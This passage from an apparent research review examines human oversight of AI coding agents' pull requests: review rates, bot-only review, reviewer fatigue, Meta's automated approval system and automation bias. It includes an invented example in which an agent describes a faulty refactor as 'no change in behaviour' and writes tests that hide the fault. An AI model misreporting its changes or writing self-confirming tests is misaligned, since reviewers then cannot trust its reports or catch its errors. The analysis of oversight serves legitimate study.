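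### How often a person reviewed the change

Duma and colleagues are the source of the finding that 61.4% of agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's curated set had no recorded review. They counted a pull request as reviewed if anyone, including a bot, had left a review comment on it. A silent approval counted as no review, because they had no way to distinguish it from a change that nobody had looked at. Under this rule, people took part in reviewing 15.9% of the pull requests, and bots alone reviewed another 22.7%. (The paper's text puts joint reviews by people and bots at 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but the counts in its table give 31.09%.)

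The 61.4% partly reflects which agents and repositories are in the dataset. Codex accounts for most of the curated set. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests had no review or review request, compared with 37.6% for Claude Code and 34.6% for Cursor. Repositories differ just as much. Duma and colleagues found that 28.9% of agent-authored pull requests had no recorded review in the repositories for which AIDev has both agent- and human-authored ones. Subtracting these agent-authored pull requests from the full set gives 74.4% for the other repositories.

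Agents and humans can be compared more fairly in repositories where both wrote changes. The shares below are calculated from Duma and colleagues' counts.

| Who left review comments | Agent-authored (9,616 pull requests) | Human-authored (5,574 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only bots | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and bots | 24.4% | 14.3% |
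| Any person (the two rows above combined) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People were about as likely to comment on an agent's change as on a human's, but they rarely reviewed an agent's change without a bot also reviewing it. Review by people alone was almost three times as common for human-authored changes.

People also wrote different kinds of comments on agent-authored and human-authored pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments with text rules, which matched a manual check in 96.5% of 800 cases. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, made up 25.9% of the human comments on agent-authored pull requests and 1.6% on human-authored ones. Without these instructions and commands to other automated services, there were about 0.43 human comments per agent-authored pull request and 0.74 per human-authored one. These counts still include comments like "thanks"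 and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because the researchers couldn't reliably separate them from substantive criticism.

Instructions to an agent can be a form of review, but the category includes both careful and cursory comments. A maintainer who tells Copilot exactly which case its code gets wrong has probably read the code carefully, while writing "fix the tests" requires only a glance at the red mark for a failed test.

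*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports much more reassuring results. The share of agents' merged changes that had no human review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for humans' changes stayed at around 14%. The study covers 2,860 repositories with at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and humans. Its data extend several months past the end of AIDev and include only merged pull requests.

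The comparable figure from Duma and colleagues is the share of changes without any human comment, which was 84.1% in the full curated set and 69.9% in the repositories with both kinds of author. Their 61.4% figure isn't comparable because it treats a bot's comment as a review. The later period could explain why agents' changes appear better reviewed in *3100 Opinions*, but it can't explain the gap between the figures for humans, which are 69.2% in one study and about 14% in the other, because the human rate in *3100 Opinions* hardly changed over time. Some of that gap may come from the choice of repositories and from counting only merges, but much of it probably comes from how the studies define a review.

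One likely difference is how the studies count approvals without comments. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 37.9% of human-authored pull requests had no review comments, but only about 14% had no human review. This suggests that roughly a quarter had a recorded review without a comment, and Duma and colleagues would have counted these as unreviewed. Among agent-authored pull requests, 50.2% had no review comments.

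Another difference is that *3100 Opinions* counts a review even if the only person in the discussion is the pull request's own author. Averaged across projects over the whole period, the author was the only human participant in 40.1% of agents' merged changes and 21.5% of humans', while another person took part in 25.4% of agents' and 48.0% of humans'. If the developer who launched the agent counts as the author, these figures suggest that agents' work gets much less independent review. If the agent counts as the author, that developer is an independent reviewer too, and the share of agents' changes with independent human review rises to 65.5%, well above the 48.0% for humans. The researchers acknowledge that both readings are defensible. The better one depends on what the developer did. Someone who gave the agent a one-line task and then studied the result is close to an independent reviewer,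 but someone who dictated the design is checking their own idea.

The fall in unreviewed merges still looks real because it isn't limited to a few large projects. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the share of repositories that merged all their agents' changes without human review fell from 34% to 13%. The median time to merge an agent's change also grew from around 20 minutes to two or three hours, though a longer queue could also explain that delay. Most of the improvement came from more changes getting some review, not from more people joining each review. Projects that adopted agents later may also have been more careful from the start, which would explain some of the improvement.

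Maintainers may also have been choosing which changes to review. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests got no review, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For humans' changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change. If reviewers skip mainly low-risk changes, leaving many unreviewed does less harm than it seems to, although a bad test can hide bugs in the code it is supposed to check.

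Some agent-authored pull requests may go unreviewed because many people who use agents have write access and merge their own work, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined 2,232 pull requests from contributors who had no write access to the repository. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human-authored pull requests and 63.6% of the agent-authored ones. The odds of a human review were still about 64% lower for agents after adjusting for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the repository's popularity. Some of the unreviewed changes may be quick rejections rather than careless merges, since a maintainer can close an obviously poor pull request without reviewing it.

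### When only automated reviewers commented

Bots were the only commenters on 41% of the agent-authored pull requests in Duma and colleagues' shared repositories. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined how such pull requests fared. Of 3,109 AIDev pull requests with review comments, it focused on 2,456 whose reviewers had commented without making a formal decision. The automated reviewers in this data never approved a change or formally requested revisions, so this group included every pull request that only they had reviewed.

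| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Merged, % of all | Merged, % of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2 | 56.4 |
| More automated reviewers than people | 117 | 63.2 | 81.3 |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1 | 74.2 |
| More people than automated reviewers | 278 | 68.0 | 82.2 |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4 | 76.0 |

The first percentage column, reported by Chowdhury and colleagues, includes open pull requests in the denominator. It shows a merge rate 23 points higher for human-only review than for automated-only review. The last column, calculated from their counts, excludes open pull requests, which narrows the gap to about 20 points. The human-only group, at 76.0%, then no longer has the highest merge rate, because pull requests with more automated reviewers than human ones reach 81.3%. The automated-only group, which has the low merge rate, differs from the others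 in having no human comments.

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers can't effectively replace human ones. They may be right, but a difference in merge rates is weak evidence for it. Many automated reviewers comment on every pull request, while people tend to comment on the ones they care about. A maintainer who has lost interest in a feature will eventually close its pull request without reviewing it, so only automated reviewers will have commented, but their comments won't have affected the outcome. A lower merge rate could also mean that the automated reviewers were catching more faulty changes.

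They also suggest that unhelpful comments contributed to the rejections. They read the automated comments on the 98 rejected pull requests in the automated-only group and counted a comment as useful if it raised a serious problem, such as a crash, a security hole or a design flaw. In 59 of the 98, fewer than about a third of the comments were useful. But they didn't apply the same measure to the 127 merged pull requests in that group. If the comments on those were just as unhelpful, they don't explain the rejections. The group also includes 36 rejected pull requests on which GitHub's security scanner had commented. The scanner comments when it finds a suspected vulnerability, so it will appear more often on flawed changes.

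### Predicting the decision before review

If the decision to merge or close a pull request depended mainly on the submitted change, it might be predictable when the pull request opened. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from AIDev data in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. Their models used features such as the length of the title and description, the size of the diff, the types of files, the repository's popularity and the time of day. The models excluded everything that happened after the pull request opened, including comments and test results.

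The best model had an F1 score of 0.958 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that were correct with the share of actual merges that the model found. Projects had merged 91.8% of the pull requests in this dataset, so predicting a merge every time gives almost the same score, 0.957.

A more informative measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen merged pull request a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model reached 0.676. With equal numbers of human- and agent-authored pull requests, the highest AUC was 0.609. Pansuriya and colleagues call acceptance prediction feasible, which is generous, since the features visible at the start predict the outcome only weakly.

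The quality of the code may still have mattered, because the models didn't include what the code did. Qi and colleagues came closer to measuring this for agents' performance fixes. They classified the problem each fix addressed, the solution, the tests and any measurements, and detected no difference in these between merged and rejected fixes. Deletions did make up more of the changed lines in merged fixes, at 26% against 15% in rejected ones. Acceptance also rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from between 31% and 37% to 70%. A good record may mean that the agent suits that project's code or that the maintainers merge most of what it sends them, and we can't tell which from past merges.

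Reviewers can also often see whether a change came from an agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared merge rates for changes to the files that set up servers and cloud services. Within the same repository, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, agents' pull requests were less likely to be merged than human ones, by 4.0 percentage points when the agent's involvement wasn't disclosed and 10.4 points when it was. Across all repositories, without those adjustments, projects merged 87.4% of undisclosed agent pull requests, 76.3% of disclosed ones and 78.9% of human ones. The undisclosed ones had a higher raw rate than human ones because of the repositories in which people used agents without saying so.

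The remaining gap between disclosed and undisclosed changes could mean that reviewers are harder on work they know came from an agent. It could also mean that developers who leave the agent label on have worked less on the code themselves.

Pansuriya and colleagues found review effort even harder to predict than acceptance. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. They attribute much of the rest to reviewers' availability, project urgency and team habits, which were not inputs to the models. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports far better results on an easier question, whether an agent's pull request would be among those that require the most review effort. Its model used features such as file types and the size of the change, and reached an AUC of 0.96. The 20%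 of pull requests that it ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort ones. Projects merged 28.3% of the 33,707 pull requests in that study almost instantly.

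## Review capacity and reviewer fatigue

When a team receives more changes than it can read, how it adapts affects which changes get merged.

Review capacity is the number of changes a team can review in a given time at a stated level of care. The level of care matters because almost any team can clear its queue by reading carelessly enough. Suppose three maintainers each have five hours a week for reviewing, or 900 minutes in total. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the team's capacity is 30 changes a week. If 120 changes arrive, its capacity is still 30, and reviewing them all would leave only 7.5 minutes for each.

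Reviewer fatigue, a loss of care or accuracy caused by the amount or duration of reviewing, is a separate problem from this shortage of time. A maintainer who does all five hours on a Sunday evening may give the last change its full 30 minutes and still miss a bug they would have caught in the first hour. A break would reduce the fatigue but wouldn't add reviewing time. Burnout develops over months and can lead reviewers to quit. If one of the three maintainers quits, the other two have 600 minutes between them, or 5 minutes for each of 120 changes. All three problems can result from the same surge in submissions, like the one that overloaded the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data.

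### Four ways to handle too many changes

A team that receives 120 changes and can carefully review 30 has four options. It can read faster, postpone the other 90, reject them unread, or delegate their review to another person or a program.

To compare these options with invented numbers, suppose that 84 of the 120 changes are acceptable (q = 0.7) and 36 are faulty. Careful reviewers merge 90% of the acceptable changes and 10% of the faulty ones, while hurried reviewers merge 95% and 50%. If the maintainers read only 30 changes, they choose them at random, and a program that takes over the other 90 merges 80% of the acceptable ones and 30% of the faulty ones.

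| Response | s | f | Merge rate, % of decided changes | Changes merged | Faulty changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time for all 120 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 66 | 79 | 3.6 |
| Read faster | 0.95 | 0.50 | 81.5 | 98 | 18 |
| Postpone 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 66 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Refuse 90 unread | 0.225 | 0.025 | 16.5 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Delegate 90 to a program | 0.825 | 0.25 | 65 | 78 | 9 |

Reading faster raises the merge rate and lets through five times as many faulty changes. This assumes that hurried reviewers merge a change when they find nothing wrong. If they instead close whatever they can't understand in 7.5 minutes, s, f and the merge rate all fall.

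Postponing and refusing changes both lead to 20 merges, but the merge rate is 66% when reviewers postpone and 16.5% when they refuse. The rates differ only because postponed changes stay open, and a rate based on closed pull requests excludes them. Postponing also gets harder to sustain, since another 120 changes arrive the following week. Old changes start to conflict with newer code, and the merge rate falls when somebody eventually closes them.

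When maintainers delegate review to a program, the merge rate is almost the same as with careful review, but the project merges 9 faulty changes instead of 3.6. The result depends on the program, and one that judged code better than the maintainers would reduce the number of faulty changes merged.

Real teams mix these responses and don't choose which changes to review at random. If maintainers review the most promising changes first, the merge rate among decided changes will be higher than if they had chosen at random, and the changes still waiting will be worse than average.

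### Reading speed and defects found

CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, according to the article, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code. A maintainer with 30 minutes for a 200-line change has to read at 400 lines an hour, which rises to 1,600 if they have only 7.5 minutes.

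These limits are less certain than they sound. In a blog post about what appears to be the same study, Conley quotes its finding that reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found a below-average density of defects in 87% of cases. But reviewers may read some code quickly because it is simple and has few defects, in which case slowing down wouldn't help much. The density of defects found also doesn't show what share of defects the reviewers missed.

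CMCrossroads' advice to stop after an hour combines the two other limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour, so it isn't a measurement of fatigue either. Conley describes the study as finding that reviewers detect defects at a steady rate for about an hour, after which the rate drops. The steady rate surprises him because he would expect it to depend on the code's quality and the reviewer's experience.

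Somewhat better evidence comes from programmers using the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own work. Their reading speed was related to the share of defects they removed, even after adjusting for each developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects in their code. At that rate, a 200-line change takes an hour to review, and the three maintainers can review only 15 such changes a week.

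Assigning more reviewers to each change doesn't necessarily catch more defects. At the telecom company Lucent in the mid-1990s, researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the number of review teams across 88 inspections of a compiler. These changes had no significant effect on defect detection, but some combinations made inspections take much longer. With only 88 inspections, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a team that requires several approvals for every change may be using up reviewers' time without finding many more bugs.

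### File position and cognitive load

Attention also varies within a single review. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order affects which bugs reviewers find. In the experiment, 106 participants reviewed a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions that swapped those files.

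One bug was a missing boundary condition that denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last, a 64% reduction in the odds of finding it (p = 0.011). The other bug was a missing "break" statement that produced the wrong shipping cost for the UK. When its file came first, 26 of 50 participants (52%) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346).

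On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. They may therefore have missed more in the last file because they spent less time on it, rather than because they were more tired. More than 70% thought the position of the bug hadn't affected whether they found it. Of the 106 participants, 30 found neither bug, even though the change was small and they had no others waiting for review.

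The effect of file order looks much smaller in the histories of real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in that file. The share of files with hidden bugs rose from 56.7% among those listed first to 61.5% among those listed thirtieth. On average, buggy files came only slightly later in the list (Cohen's d was 0.044, where 0.2 is usually considered small).

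This is a rough measure of what reviewers missed. More than half of the files met the definition, and a later bug fix may be unrelated to the reviewed change. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so comparing positions also partly means comparing large pull requests with small ones. The experiment is better evidence that position can matter, at least for some bugs, while the project histories suggest that position explains little of the variation in bugs.

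The same project histories give better evidence of how attention spreads across a large change. Each additional file in a pull request reduced by about 8.7% the odds that any particular file received a comment, so ten more files would cut those odds by about 60%. A file without comments may still have been read, but maintainers with 7.5 minutes for a 20-file change have about 22 seconds per file.

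Cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, may matter more for some bugs than for others. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues on working memory, the limited information a person can keep in mind during a task. Reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding delocalised defects, which they could recognise only by connecting code in different places. The relationship was weak for other kinds of defect. If a tired or interrupted reviewer has less working memory available, they may still notice a missing check within one function but overlook that a second file relies on the old behaviour. However, the experiment compared people with different capacities, so it doesn't establish what happens to one person over a long session.

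### Long sessions and rare faults

Psychologists have studied two other effects in tasks that resemble review in some ways. The first, the vigilance decrement, is a decline in people's ability to detect occasional signals the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, after radar operators had trouble staying alert for submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour.

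People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as simulated baggage screening shows with weapons. This low-prevalence effect occurs partly because screeners become readier to decide that a bag is safe, which also reduces false alarms. If code reviewers respond to rare faults in the same way, they will merge a larger share of both faulty and acceptable changes, so f and s will both rise.

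Reviewers could miss a larger share of an agent's faults as the agent improves, though this is inferred from other tasks, not from code review. Suppose reviewers merge 20% of faulty changes when half of an agent's changes are faulty, and 40% when only 5% are. Out of 1,000 changes, they would merge 100 faulty ones from the weaker agent and 20 from the stronger one. The stronger agent would still be much safer to use, but reviewers who stayed as alert as before would have merged only 10 of its faulty changes.

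The effect may not carry over fully to code review. Unlike someone watching a clock face, a reviewer can run the code, ask the author a question or come back to it the next day. Reviewers also find something to comment on fairly often. Rahman, Codabux and Roy cite earlier work in which about 75% of the defects found in review concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, not whether it worked. Finding those defects might keep reviewers alert, or it might use up their attention so that they miss a rare functional bug.

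### How reviewers choose what to read

Some of the same researchers surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Most respondents (78.2%) had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were substantially AI-produced. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

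Many reviewers now check whether an AI-authored pull request is worth reading closely before reviewing it. Of the reviewers, 66.5% wanted automated tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change, and 13.4% reviewed AI-authored pull requests last.

The respondents also selected reasons for postponing or skipping a review:

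| Reason for postponing or skipping an AI-authored pull request | Respondents selecting it, % |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9 |
| Very large change with no clear way to divide it | 51.0 |
| Changed behaviour without tests | 51.0 |
| Unfamiliar code without context or rationale | 46.4 |
| Failing tests with no attempt to fix them | 39.7 |
| Contributor had ignored earlier comments | 33.9 |

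Postponing changes with vague descriptions is a sensible way to save time, but it makes merge rates harder to compare. A vague description may be a sign of poor code, in which case postponing the change protects the project. It may also come from an agent that writes good code but vague summaries. Watanabe and colleagues found that agents describe their work quite differently, so reviewers who select by description could postpone one agent's acceptable changes more often than another's.

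The respondents also expected more explanation when they thought AI had written a change. For a refactoring that had passed its automated tests, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-authored revision without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI-authored one. The gap was smaller for documentation, where the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. These gaps may overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about human-authored changes always came first and the one about AI-authored changes emphasized explanation more. Still, if reviewers act on these preferences, s will be lower for an agent's refactorings than for equally good human ones.

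When asked about newcomers who seemed to submit AI-written changes without much involvement, 55.6% of respondents wanted the contributor to demonstrate understanding before review, while only 12.6% would close apparently unmodified AI output. Of the 200 substantive written answers about changed habits, only 18 (9%) described using AI to sort or check changes before human review, compared with 90 (45%) that described limits such as smaller pull requests, queues or rejection. These are respondents' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may describe themselves as more patient than they are on a busy day.

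Reviewers report strain from agents' code. Of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 55 (43%) expressed frustration at having to do the submitter's debugging or checking. One respondent had replaced detailed comments on low-effort submissions with a single checklist because this was "less exhausting for reviewers". But the survey didn't measure fatigue, so it can't establish whether reviewers miss more bugs after several hours of agents' changes, or whether those changes tire them more than human ones of the same size. Rahman, Alam and colleagues leave the effects on fatigue to future controlled and field studies. A controlled study could plant known bugs in agents' and humans' changes, randomise the order, and compare how many bugs reviewers find early and late in a session.

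### Delegated review at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system Meta uses on a large scale to approve and merge changes without a human reviewer. In the preceding year, the number of changes per developer per month had grown by 51%, and more than 80% of that growth was attributed to AI agents. The average change by a human developer had also roughly doubled in size. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, but the paper doesn't give the percentages.

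RADAR first checks who or what produced a change and whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules, among other things. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident (a failure in Meta's live services). By default, a human-authored change must be among the 5% with the lowest estimated risk. For AI-generated changes, the cutoff is usually the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for approved task types with a good safety record.

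Next, a language model reads the code. It can approve the change only if every part falls into a category considered safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Approved AI-generated changes then wait for a set period during which a person can reject them. Some fully predictable automated edits skip the risk score and the language model because Meta has already approved the program that makes them.

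RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed (Meta's word for merged) 331,720 of them, or about 62%. That rate isn't comparable with an agent's merge rate on GitHub, because RADAR sends the changes it declines to human reviewers, who may still merge them.

Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production-incident rate. Much of the difference probably comes from the selection of low-risk changes, so these ratios are not strong evidence that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. Incidents would then be 13.5 times as common in the flagged group as in the rest, before any review. RADAR's usual cutoffs are much stricter, and its eligibility rules exclude further risks.

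The denominator may also lower the rates, because it includes every change RADAR reviewed. Some of those changes may never have landed, and those couldn't have caused an incident or needed reverting. Reverts and incidents also leave out bugs that nobody has noticed, so they don't measure RADAR's f.

Some evidence favours RADAR. Domain experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is rather unclear. This suggests human review would have added little protection against incidents for these changes. A stronger test would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to human reviewers and follow both groups. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes randomly.

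They also report that median review time, including waiting, was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones. This comparison has the same selection problem, because simple changes would probably have been quicker to review anyway. Their claim of an "over 330%" reduction in time to close can't be right as written, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

Delegating the easiest changes may still help with the rest by giving human reviewers more time for the ones that need judgment. But those remaining changes will be harder on average, so a team whose queue has halved may need more than half its old reviewing time.

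## Automation bias and changes that look right

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still merge a faulty change because they trust the tool that made it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment such as aircraft controls. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran flight simulations in which people worked with a computer aid that was usually right. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine when it is wrong, even if other instruments contradict it.

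Both errors can happen in code review. Suppose an automated reviewer comments on three lines of a diff, and a maintainer checks those lines and merges the change. If another line has a bug, the maintainer has made an error of omission. If the automated reviewer suggests a "fix" that breaks working code and the maintainer applies it, that is an error of commission. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example involving a pull request's description. An AI tool links a minor interface change to an unrelated issue, and the contributor approves the link without checking it. Other tools then write a misleading summary and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

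A coding agent fits the definition less well, because it writes the change instead of advising someone whether to merge it. But its description, comments and passing tests together imply that the change works, and a reviewer can accept that without checking. A bias toward approving agents' diffs would make f in the merge formula higher for agents' changes than for human changes with the same faults. A reviewer who merges an agent's faulty change isn't necessarily biased, since they might have merged the same change from a colleague.

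Fatigue would also affect reviews of a colleague's changes and should ease after a break, while automation bias can affect the first review of the morning. Justified trust is harder to tell apart from bias. If 99 of an agent's last 100 documentation fixes were correct, it's reasonable to read the next one quickly and accept that a mistake will occasionally get through. Trust becomes bias when reviewers check less than they should, given the agent's record and the harm a mistake could do.

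Anchoring is a tendency to stay too close to the first figure or account you encounter. A reviewer who reads "no change in behaviour" at the top of a pull request may look for signs that this is true, whoever wrote it. An experimenter could separate anchoring from automation bias by keeping the description the same and changing only the author's name.

### A small diff with a hidden fault

In this invented example, an agent tidies up a Python function that sets how many times a program retries a failed request. Users can choose a whole number in their settings, and the default is 3. The agent describes the change as "Simplify retry settings. No change in behaviour."

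```diff
- def retry_limit(settings):
-     if "retries" in settings:
-         return settings["retries"]
-     return 3
+ DEFAULT_RETRIES = 3
+
+ def retry_limit(settings):
+     """Return the user's retry limit, or the default if none is set."""
+     return settings.get("retries") or DEFAULT_RETRIES
+
+ def test_uses_the_users_limit():
+     assert retry_limit({"retries": 5}) == 5
+
+ def test_uses_default_when_none_is_set():
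+     assert retry_limit({}) == DEFAULT_RETRIES
```

Someone skimming this change sees a shorter function, a named constant in place of a bare 3, and a comment that explains the purpose. Each of the two cases in the comment has a passing test.

When a user has set the limit to 0, the old function returns 0, but the new one returns 3 because Python's "or" treats zero as false. A user who had turned retries off, perhaps because repeating a payment request could charge a customer twice, now gets three retries. A careful reviewer might check this case in about a minute, but they would have to think of it themselves because nothing in the diff mentions zero.

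The tests miss the fault because they cover the same two cases as the code. If the agent assumed that a limit is either set to a positive number or missing, that assumption would shape both the code and the tests. The agent could even have added a test that expects 3 when the setting is 0, which would pass and make the fault look deliberate. Human authors make this mistake too when they test their own code. A test written for the old function would have been more useful, because its author didn't have the new code in mind.

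Suppose that 20% of an agent's changes are faulty and that every acceptable change passes its tests. If independent tests let through 30% of the faulty changes, about 7% of the changes that pass are faulty. If the agent's own tests usually repeat its mistakes and let through 90% of the faulty changes, about 18% of the changes that pass are faulty, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass.

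### What practitioners think polish does

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* starts with no-review rates but mainly proposes a theory of how agents affect review. The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the ideas in each document and attached a supporting quote to every label. The researchers then worked out by hand how the ideas were connected. The theory has 26 concepts and 67 relationships between them, most of which are claims that more of one thing increases or decreases another.

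Code has surface plausibility when it looks clean and follows the usual style of its language. According to the theory, this makes reviewers less suspicious, so they read less deeply, approve faster and miss more. Polish also makes the faults themselves harder to see. As one practitioner put it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones".

Unclear intent also makes review harder, because agents often submit code without explaining the reasons for it, and there may be nobody to ask. The reviewer has to work out what the change is for before judging it, which takes time and is discouraging. Even with full effort, they may judge it less accurately. In the retry example, a reviewer might wonder why the old code checked for the setting explicitly, and the person who launched the agent might not know.

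A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code reads it more closely, finds more faults and takes longer. According to the theory, reviewers become less sceptical when the code looks polished and more sceptical when they notice that an agent's output varies from one run to the next.

These ideas don't predict whether agents' merge rates should rise or fall. Polish would lead reviewers to merge more faulty changes, raising f, and perhaps more acceptable ones, raising s. Unclear intent could lower s if reviewers give up on good changes they can't understand. Scepticism should lower f. All three effects could be present in a team whose merge rate stays the same, because they could offset each other.

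The theory is based on what practitioners wrote, so it can't establish whether any of these effects exist or how large they are. The researchers describe it as proposed, not validated. They acknowledge that their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters and companies promoting their products, and that AI may have written some of the documents. An opinion may also be widespread because people read each other's posts. The theory is still useful for designing experiments because it separates the quality of the code from how good it looks.

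### The evidence reviewers want

Reviewers' accounts suggest that they are wary of agents' changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people matching questions about human- and AI-authored pull requests. These appear to be the same people as in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and by emailing developers from open-source projects, including some in AIDev.

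Most respondents (64.9%) initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, while 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. The table gives some of their other answers.

| Respondents' answer | Human-authored, % | AI-authored, % |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7 | 15.5 |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0 | 23.8 |
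| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| Check difficult logic by running or inspecting tests | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| Check difficult logic by simulating it mentally | 56.4 | 46.2 |
| Check difficult logic by rewriting some of it | 11.1 | 20.5 |
| Approve despite an unresolved doubt, and document it | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4 | 43.9 |
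| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6 | 29.3 |

More respondents used tests to check AI-authored changes, but fewer considered tests enough to approve them. This makes sense if the agent wrote the tests. Several respondents complained of superficial AI-generated tests, although Rahman and colleagues note that the survey doesn't establish that such tests are less reliable in general.

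For AI-authored changes, the most common standard became being able to reason through all the critical cases, yet fewer respondents said they simulated the logic mentally. Perhaps they reasoned by running the code or rewriting it, or they may have been describing a standard that they don't always meet. The survey suggests that they used different checks rather than additional ones, since they selected slightly fewer ways of checking difficult logic for AI-authored changes (2.90 on average, compared with 3.03).

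When asked in an open question what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 of the 225 people who answered described them as harder. Of those, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. The question's wording invited complaints, so the answers are better for identifying reasons than for measuring how common each problem is.

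As in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the fixed order of the questions may have affected the answers, and respondents may have guessed what the researchers expected. Some options were also worded differently for human- and AI-authored changes, but the options about tests, reasoning and blocking were worded the same, so wording can't explain the differences in those answers.

Even if reviewers do block changes when they have doubts, this wouldn't help much with the retry example, because they have to notice that something is uncertain first and little in the change would lead them to. A reviewer could truthfully report being strict about unresolved doubts and still approve that diff within a minute.

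People can also be wrong about how well they have checked. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants wrote code rather than reviewing it, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat reviewers' belief that they were vigilant as proof that they were.

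### Experiments with authorship labels

Experiments can test directly whether people judge code differently when they think AI wrote it. If reviewers defer to AI, they should accept more changes when those changes are labeled as AI-written, especially faulty ones.

An early experiment by Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, while recording their eye movements and brain activity. It found a small difference in the opposite direction, with students accepting the machine-labelled pull requests less often. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool from before large language models, so attitudes may have changed since.

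In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 28 participants faulty Copilot code to check and repair, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who knew did better at both tasks. They also used tools for tracing how parts of the code connect more often (4.6 times on average, compared with 2.8), though the evidence for this difference is weak by the usual 0.05 standard (p = 0.078). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the participants couldn't reliably recognise machine-made code unaided, and warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label if nearly every change has one.

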